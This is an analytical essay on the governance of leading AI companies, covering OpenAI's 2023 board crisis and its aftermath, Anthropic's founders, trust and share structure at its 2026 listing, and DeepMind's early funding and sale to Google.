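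On Wednesday 29 November, Altman formally returned and OpenAI published the terms. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was the third director. Microsoft got a seat as an observer without a vote. The old board won some concessions, including that Altman did not get his board seat back yet and that the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

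### Why a board with full legal power lost

The directors still had the legal power to refuse on the Monday night. Sutskever had changed sides, but the other three were a majority of the four remaining directors, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. But the directors could not make anyone stay, and without its researchers OpenAI would have been worth very little to investors or to the mission.

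The letter seems to support the simplest explanation, that Altman was popular, but its 747 signatures are better evidence that staff thought the company would collapse without him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also wanted Altman back, although she said under oath that by that autumn he had not always been honest with her. If the two people who had supplied the case against Altman could call for his return, the signatures are weak evidence of how many employees trusted him. Each new signature also made it riskier for the remaining staff to stay while others left. Sutskever had expected staff not to feel strongly either way.

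Staff also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Thrive also led the investors' campaign to bring Altman back. The purchase went ahead after his return, and OpenAI completed it early in 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion. Employees could have signed to support Altman or to protect the sale, so the letter isn't evidence of which motive mattered more. The outside directors had no shares, but they depended on people who did, which undermines the idea that the company's unusual structure had kept money out of the decision.

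The board also explained itself badly. It gave a one-sentence reason and kept the 52 pages behind it private. The directors may have had good grounds for this, since most of the screenshots would have pointed to Murati, whom they had just put in charge. But staff therefore had no evidence to weigh against a leader they knew. Both of the interim chief executives whom the board chose in those days undermined its position, Murati by working to bring Altman back and Shear by demanding proof. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports that Murati testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that their handling "caused complete and utter chaos".

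Publishing the memos would probably not have saved the decision. Much of their content was second-hand, and a reader could have used the Y Combinator claim to dismiss the rest. A careful inquiry beforehand might have helped more, because it could have given the directors first-hand witnesses willing to defend the decision on the Friday.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to quit believable. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and colleagues, and has no reason to think the others will follow. Nadella offered to hire the whole group, under the same leader, at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing. He could also wait, because he expected Microsoft to benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for him. Other employers were recruiting too, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match researchers' salaries, so the board would have lost people in any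 case. But only Microsoft offered to take everyone, which probably mattered most because it let staff act together, whatever their reasons for wanting Altman back.

Altman didn't have to be irreplaceable in his daily work for this to happen. In his message on returning, he wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". A few days earlier, his executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return. Both could be true, because OpenAI depended on Altman to keep its staff from leaving, and a board can't fix that by finding a more skilled manager.

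### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the new board to oversee the promised review. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and others. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal, and that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. The directors expected removing him to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted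 quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. This conduct is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement of 17 November. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The most important finding is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason it thinks good, including a loss of confidence, so the finding means only that the directors broke no rule in dismissing him and were not obliged to do it. The summary confirms that the directors believed he had not been candid, but doesn't say whether he had in fact misled them.

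One of the episodes in Sutskever's document to the directors concerned a safety review. The directors may have objected more to Altman's account of that review than to any danger in the model itself, which would fit both the summary's finding about safety and Toner's testimony about candour and oversight.

OpenAI released only a summary of the report that WilmerHale submitted, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). It never published the full findings, the names of the people interviewed, or the documents and management problems that the lawyers examined. Taylor told reporters that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust". From this record, an outsider can't tell whether WilmerHale cleared Altman of dishonesty, confirmed some of it or chose not to decide.

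The people who commissioned the review also had a stake in its result. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning report would have called that deal into question. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The board, which still included D'Angelo, unanimously called Altman and Brockman the right leaders. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which would let someone in Murati's position reach the directors without going through a colleague.

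### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and repeatedly to Altman himself. They also obtained the memos from 2023, and notes Dario Amodei wrote during his years at OpenAI. They described these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

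In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the article, Farrow and Marantz said the case against Altman was a build-up of small episodes. They did not find that Sutskever had seen something terrible, as people had speculated for two and a half years. Some episodes were trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking. Other allegations were serious, including that he had concealed some of his financial interests and misled directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed.

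The article also describes a plan that OpenAI's leaders once discussed, in which countries including China and Russia would compete for access to its future AI. Some staff threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that the plan was one of many ideas and was never carried out. The episode is better evidence about the leaders' judgement than about Altman's honesty, since nobody claims he hid the plan from the people who objected.

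Farrow said that most of the reporters' sources had found they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. That proportion isn't statistically meaningful, because the reporters looked for people who knew about the disputes, and people with a grievance are often readier to talk. But the number of separate accounts makes a simple vendetta by two or three rivals less likely. Altman partly conceded the point, telling the reporters that he had a tendency to please people, that it had caused problems, and that he had changed over time. Farrow thought he was sincere about this and didn't accept the harshest descriptions of him, such as "Machiavellian".

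According to Farrow, Altman can persuade groups who want conflicting things that he shares the concerns of each, an ability Farrow called extraordinarily useful in business. It probably helped Altman recruit worried researchers and raise money from investors with very different aims. The same ability is dangerous when he deals with a board, because directors may feel reassured without having learned what they needed to know.

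### Sworn testimony about his honesty

The trial of Musk's lawsuit began in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves, and he wanted the court to remove Altman from the board. His lawyers made Altman's truthfulness central to the case. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), they confronted Altman with former colleagues' testimony and with criticism from earlier in his career. They cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people.

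| Witness | Testimony about Altman | How the witness knew | Position and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | "Not always" honest with her by autumn 2023; undermined her and set executives against one another | Worked directly under him | Runs Thinking Machines Lab |
| Ilya Sutskever | Confirmed writing of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Partly his own dealings, largely Murati's material | Runs Safe Superintelligence; had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 |
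| Helen Toner | A pattern concerning honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | Served on the board | Lost her seat when he returned |
| Joshua Achiam | Honest with him "in all of my direct experiences" | Worked with him | OpenAI official |
| Bret Taylor | Forthright about his conflicts of interest | Joined the board after the dismissal | Chairs OpenAI's board |
| Sam Altman | "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" | Himself | Defendant |

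Murati's testimony is the most valuable. She gave at least one specific example, reported in Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo, now described under oath by the person Altman told. It is still one person's account, and she now runs a competing company. She also testified that her problems with Altman were very much about management. In 2023, when she held his job and could have let him go, she helped him get it back.

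Sutskever's testimony adds less than it seems to, because so much of his document came from Murati that the two are not independent witnesses on most episodes. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes the year he spent collecting evidence for the board. But his financial interests make him more credible than an ordinary rival. In 2025 he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had something to lose by damaging its chief executive.

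There's no reason to disbelieve Achiam's favourable evidence, but it doesn't contradict Murati's. She complained that Altman told different people opposite things, and someone who heard only one consistent version would have found him honest. Taylor's evidence concerned a narrower matter, conflicts of interest. Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. Altman said that he generally stood aside from decisions where he might have a conflict, and Taylor testified that Altman had sent the board a note listing his conflicts before it updated its policy. That supports his honesty towards the new board, which had already made clear that it was watching the subject.

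Altman disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest and said he didn't believe he had misled people in business. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of offering "character assassination" instead of evidence. The lawyers also reminded the jury that nearly the whole company had signed the 2023 letter, though for the reasons given earlier, the letter doesn't show whether the signers thought he was honest. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk, too, "creating chaos" among executives.

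The testimony makes it likely that Altman gave colleagues conflicting accounts on matters where they needed to rely on him. It is much weaker evidence that he lied deliberately, because few of the published episodes have a first-hand witness, and whether several of them were lies depends on what he intended. Murati also testified that he kept leading the same way after his return, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. She left OpenAI in 2024, so her testimony can't settle whether he has changed since, as he told the New Yorker he has.

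### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had filed his claims after the legal deadline. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the case.

The court therefore decided only that Musk had sued too late. It made no finding on the 2023 dismissal, or on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit, whether they had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Altman had lied to anyone. Musk's lawyer had told the jurors in closing that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman, but they could reach a verdict on the deadline without deciding whether they believed him. Altman kept his post because the claim failed, and neither he nor his critics can fairly cite the verdict as a judgement of his character. Musk said he would appeal,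 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

### Who can remove Altman now

Since the reorganisation of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to step in if the company's own board refuses to dismiss Altman. This adds little to the protection OpenAI had against a bad chief executive in 2023, when a single board had to act, because the two boards overlap so heavily that largely the same people would have to overrule themselves. If a simple majority is enough, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could force his dismissal, and Altman himself would have a vote.

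The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked the reorganisation, but they allowed it on conditions. They have no vote on who runs the company, though their conditions govern how the directors decide. The California agreement requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. If directors again wanted to dismiss Altman, this time because he was making the company's models less safe, the rule would prevent them from keeping him merely to protect the share price. It is much less clear that the rule would cover a dismissal for lack of candour. WilmerHale found that the 2023 decision hadn't arisen from safety concerns, so directors facing the same facts today might still have to weigh the cost to shareholders.

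The practical obstacles from 2023 remain. OpenAI's staff and investors could again threaten to leave or sue, and they have more money at stake now that the company plans to sell shares to the public. The directors would also have fewer people to put in Altman's place, because Murati and several other senior executives have left. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Verge, describes how Brockman took over their work. He took charge of products when Fidji Simo, who ran them, went on medical leave, and then of nearly all commercial operations in a reorganisation. By August 2026 he was running the company day to day and answering only to Altman.

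Brockman's wider role could make Altman easier to replace, because a second person now knows how the whole company works. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's last dismissal, so a board that dismissed Altman again would risk losing both men.

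## Anthropic: seven founders and a trust

In December 2020, Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice-president of research. Early in 2021 he and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive. Unlike Altman, he had a record of technical achievement, and his co-founders had already worked with him when they chose to follow him.

### What the founders had done at OpenAI

The founders' reputation rested largely on two papers from 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ten researchers measured how a language model's loss, the error it makes in predicting the next piece of text, falls as the model grows. They found that loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, as long as the model also got enough data and training. The gain was small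 but so regular that researchers could estimate a far larger model's loss before paying to train it. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and Amodei gave guidance.

The far larger model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters against GPT-2's 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it, lists Tom Brown first among four joint lead authors. Kaplan and McCandlish are credited with predicting that a model that large would keep improving. Amodei's name comes last, the usual place for the senior researcher.

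These credits are better evidence of the group's ability than of Amodei's. He directed the research and helped with the training, but others led the work on each paper. Alec Radford, who had started the GPT series, stayed at OpenAI. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that the original formula had favoured model size too heavily over data. Still, Amodei had backed scaling before most of the field believed in it, and GPT-3 proved him largely right.

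The table draws on Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* for most of the founders' roles.

| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Post at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Vice-president of safety and policy | President; chairs the board |
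| Tom Brown | Joint lead author on GPT-3 | Chief compute officer |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant while a physics professor; co-led the scaling research | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-led the scaling research | Chief architect |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Leads the Anthropic Institute |
| Christopher Olah | Led research on what happens inside models | Leads the same research |

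Before OpenAI, Daniela Amodei worked in campaign politics and then managed risk at the payments company Stripe. She now runs Anthropic's operations, and Observer reported that the chief technology officer and the chief architect answer to her. Her brother therefore does only part of what most chief executives do.

### Why they left

Most accounts give safety as the reason. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Some had cared about the subject long before they had a company to promote. In 2016, Amodei and Olah helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential paper on how AI systems could go wrong.

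Amodei has put more weight on trust and control. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over the Microsoft deal, and that he had not opposed selling products, having helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to build your own with people you trust. Karen Hao's reporting suggests that Microsoft's terms did matter to some of the researchers around him. If Sutskever was even roughly right that Amodei had asked to run all of OpenAI's research as a condition of staying, the founders left partly because they had lost an argument about who should be in charge.

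When OpenAI announced the departures, it wrongly predicted that the group's new project would probably focus more on research than on products. Anthropic released its Claude models in early 2023, and WGCU puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Anthropic's leaders argue that they can only study the safety of the most capable models by building them, which takes a lot of money.

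Nobody is known to have competed with Amodei for the chief executive's post. He had been the most senior researcher in the group, and people who knew his work gave up good jobs to join him. Their decision is stronger evidence of his ability than an investor's opinion, because they had seen how he ran a research team. But they were a self-selected group, since colleagues who thought less of him had no reason to follow.

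### The first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on catastrophic risks from AI for years, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed as one of OpenAI's governors, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic had no product yet, so the investors could judge only the founders' research and stated plans.

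Some of the investors also had personal ties to the founders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, through which Moskovitz does much of his giving, made a grant to OpenAI and disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its own technical advisers. Amodei also shared a house with Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky later married her and joined Anthropic, and Financial Express notes that her declared holding includes his stock. Such ties can bias an investor, but they also gave Moskovitz's circle years of direct knowledge of Dario Amodei, much as Graham had of Altman.

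The next round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, led the round and was then a prominent donor to work on AI risk. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. If so, Amodei accepted the investment but judged Bankman-Fried better than many investors did.

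Shared beliefs about safety therefore explain the first two funding rounds better than any business record. From 2023, the large sums came from Google and Amazon, which wanted to sell Anthropic computing power, and from investors who could see its revenue. Observer reported that the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November.

### The Trust and the five classes of share

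Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that all the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them towards shareholders' financial interests. This is a problem when a company's products can harm people who never agreed to the risk, as pollution or a bank failure can. Anthropic therefore let people with no financial interest in the company choose directors. The outside lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company saw it as "a kind of modest experiment".

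Anthropic's founders had no special votes for the company's first five years. That changed shortly before the company sold shares to the public. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to protect its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. A month later the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir is a software company whose three founders hold a special class of share that keeps their combined votes just under half.

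The prospectus of October 2026 set out the result:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F, a single share | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including on three of the seven directors | No |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
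| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains. Once one has left, the other six could tie three to three, and outside shareholders would then decide.

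Benjamin Mann has no vote on the Class F share, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and was one of GPT-3's four lead authors. The prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder". Clark and Daniela Amodei, who worked mainly on policy and management at OpenAI, do have votes, so research credits can't have been the test for belonging to Founder LLC.

The founders also hold ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express puts each founder's holding at 1.6% of total voting power after the listing, or about 11% for the seven. Together with the Class F share, these shares give the founders roughly 61% of general votes if they all agree.

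### Removing Amodei against the founders' will

At the listing, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director, whom Anthropic had not named by late September, were due to fill the three seats elected by Class F and Class A shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If all seven directors voted on dismissing Dario Amodei and those three backed him, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote to dismiss him. Unlike OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, they would not need an insider's help.

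If any of the four refused, the dismissal would fail. The trustees could then replace that director with someone who would vote for it. But the Trust had only four trustees for its five seats when the prospectus came out, so a two-two split was possible. Removing a director for refusing to dismiss someone would also look bad, and the trustees would have to explain it to staff and investors.

The founders could not stop any of this with the Class F share, but they could keep Amodei on the board, because his seat is one of the three they control. The Straits Times reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or do something that counts as "cause". Dismissal without cause isn't on that list, so Amodei could apparently lose his job, remain a director alongside his successor, and keep his vote on the Class F share.

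The founders could not dismiss him by themselves either. If four of them turned against him, they could replace all three of the directors they elect, but they would still need a vote from one of the four directors the Trust chose. The Trust, by contrast, can remove a chief executive without the founders' agreement.

OpenAI's directors also had enough votes in 2023, and they lost because the staff were ready to leave. Anthropic's board would face a harder version of that problem. Amodei's co-founders run the company's computing, science and model design, and at least some of them would probably leave with him. The directors could perhaps survive losing one or two of them, but hardly all six. In practice they could remove Amodei only if several of the other founders accepted the decision, whatever the share classes allow.

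The Trust's directors may also own stock, unlike the outsiders on OpenAI's old board. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director and the co-founder of Netflix, holds 9,410 shares worth about $780,000 at the offer price, which is too little to influence a billionaire. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. The money would go to charity, but he might still care what the shares were worth.

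### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Under the 2023 arrangement, the required majority grew over time. The lawyers' reason was that Anthropic would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

Critics thought this escape route might make the arrangement worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on an online forum, said that Anthropic had published too few details for anyone to check whether the Trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that under the company's charter the Trust's special share would exist permanently unless the Trust chose otherwise. That answered part of the criticism, because shareholders could not wait for the share to expire, but it did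 not show how hard it was to change the Trust's powers.

Both posts predate the 2026 structure, which has changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. Outside shareholders can't do so alone, because they have less than 49.9% of general votes and could not reach even a simple majority without the founders.

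This removes much of the old worry that investors would abolish the Trust to protect their profits. But the Trust is supposed to supervise the founders, and they now need only their own staff's support to defeat it. The 2023 letter at OpenAI suggests that staff might side with a dismissed chief executive. Anthropic's employees own stock too, and most of them chose to work for the founders. They would be most likely to side with the founders if the Trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, which is when the Trust matters most. The directors would still have an advantage, because a dismissal could take effect at once, while the founders would need time to organise a vote against it.

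The employees could also refuse. If the founders wanted to abolish the Trust because it was blocking a dangerous but profitable product, some of the researchers who joined Anthropic for its safety work would probably object. Class E gives them a formal way to object, which OpenAI's staff didn't have in 2023.

The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. The Straits Times adds that the founders' successors count towards that number, so the arrangement could outlast the seven founders. After it ends, the Trust will still elect most of the board, and public shareholders will control the other seats. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the Trust obtaining the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules in that case. The directors chosen by the new holder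 would then interpret those rules.

### Are the founders "distinctly equipped"?

In the prospectus, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As evidence, it said it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and had decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial reason to put profit before safety.

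The company also pointed out that its whole founding team is still there, which it called unusual in the industry, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Most of OpenAI's original founders have left. Seven people who have stayed together through five years of rapid growth probably trust one another, and sharing control among seven is safer than giving it to one person, as SpaceX did with Musk. But their loyalty could make it harder for them to turn against Amodei if he deserved it.

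Forgoing image generators is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the company was short of computing power and its text and coding models were selling very well. A purely commercial firm might have made the same choice. Restricting Mythos Preview is better evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices, because Anthropic had already paid to build the model and gave up some of the sales. But Mowshowitz noted that the company told investors it would not slow down by itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. In his reading, it downplayed both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

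The obvious weakness in Anthropic's claim that its founders are "distinctly equipped" is that they run the company. Nobody independent compared them with other candidates. Protos objected that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness "on faith" because they can't vote to change the arrangement. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic itself warned buyers that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes it harder to remove directors.

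Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, even though her brother is the chief executive. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, so the body meant to provide independent oversight also makes it possible for a founder to help choose directors. The practical effect is limited, since the trustees choose their own four directors. But Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, and the Trust's directors have to rely on Hastings to lead them when they want to discuss the Amodeis in private.

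Anthropic describes the Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, who did make his career in AI safety, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now observes OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these may be well able to judge whether a chief executive is honest, which is what OpenAI's directors had to decide, but they would need outside help to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

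*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a harsher post on an effective altruism forum, described Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also accused the company of using concealed agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. In 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had routinely put terms barring criticism into severance agreements and that this conflicted with its mission. He said it would stop doing so and would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the agreements. The post called that claim "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who said the secrecy was explicit. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreements, but the terms would have kept useful information from the trustees and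 the public.

The Trust has chosen directors, but it is not known to have overruled the founders on anything important. That could mean the founders have behaved well, or that the trustees have been unwilling to challenge them.

### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Including $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the company and its founders took in more than $107 billion. According to bdnews24's *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), the company was worth up to $1.5 trillion that day, or about $2 trillion counting all the stock it has promised to staff.

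Some people had expected unusual governance to put investors off. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure spoiled its share sale, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to loosen its agreement with the state attorneys general. Anthropic's sale suggests that investors will accept having almost no say if they want the shares badly enough, but it doesn't show that they approve of the founders. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they track, would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Another analyst told bdnews24 that some buyers may have feared missing a rare chance to invest in a leading AI company.

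The founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for about $280 million and kept an equal vote on the Class F share.

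## Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI: Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman

Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a researcher who expected machines to match human intelligence within decades. The founders sold the company after four years and lost their votes with it, whereas Anthropic's founders arranged to keep control of theirs. Hassabis and Suleyman both went on to run AI work at much larger companies, and in 2026 their superiors changed their jobs.

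### How DeepMind won its investors

Hassabis played chess at four and was among the best players of his age at twelve, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ντέμης Χασάμπης* (2026). He bought his first computer with tournament winnings and worked for a video-game company at 16. After studying computer science at Cambridge, he started a games studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005 after releasing two games. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2007 he and his colleagues showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new scenes. The journal *Science* counted this among the year's ten breakthroughs. Unlike Altman, Hassabis had a scientific result of his own before he sought funding for an AI laboratory, but his one business had failed.

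Suleyman had no research background. He was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. At DeepMind he looked after the business side and later the applications of its research.

The company had no product to show investors, and few respectable scientists then talked about building human-level AI, so Hassabis and Legg looked for rich people who already believed in it. Cade Metz tells the story in *Genius Makers* (2021). In 2010 they spoke at a conference sponsored by the investor Peter Thiel and were invited to a party at his house. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he told him that the game works so well because of the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel asked them back the next day to explain their company, and his fund invested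 about £1.4 million. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, also invested. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk put in $5 million partly to keep an eye on the technology.

The chess conversation got Hassabis a hearing and showed he could be persuasive, but it gave Thiel little evidence of whether DeepMind could do the research. The first good evidence came in December 2013, when seven DeepMind researchers described a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It beat earlier methods on six of the seven games tested and an expert human player on three.

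### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Facebook wanted it too. Metz reports that Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg at dinner by bringing up other fashionable technologies, and lost interest when Zuckerberg sounded just as excited about them as about AI. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to put together a rival offer because he didn't want Google's co-founder Larry Page to control advanced AI. His attempt failed, which helps explain why he liked Altman's proposal the following year to build AI before Google did.

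DeepMind's founders gained a parent company that could pay for years of research without revenue. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and that year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that money from investors, as OpenAI was starting to do.

Without shares, the founders tried to protect themselves by contract. Google accepted a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology and agreed to set up an ethics board. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave that board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

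### The ethics board and the talks on independence

The board seems to have met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and an aide told Isaacson that Musk thought the exercise was worthless. A few months later Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google never published the board's membership or any decision it made.

DeepMind's plan for outside supervision was flawed regardless of anyone's intentions, because the outsiders who knew and cared enough about advanced AI to supervise a laboratory were also the people most likely to fund another one. Google had also appointed the board by agreement with DeepMind, which it owned outright, so nobody outside could insist that the board meet.

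The founders then tried to change who owned the laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One of their ideas was a company with no shareholders, a form British nonprofits often use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2017 they told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and the Journal reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

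Google had little reason to agree. It had bought the company and was covering its losses, and DeepMind's founders could only promise to stay or threaten to leave with as many researchers as would follow. Most of those researchers would have needed another employer with computing power like Google's, and no company is known to have made them an offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

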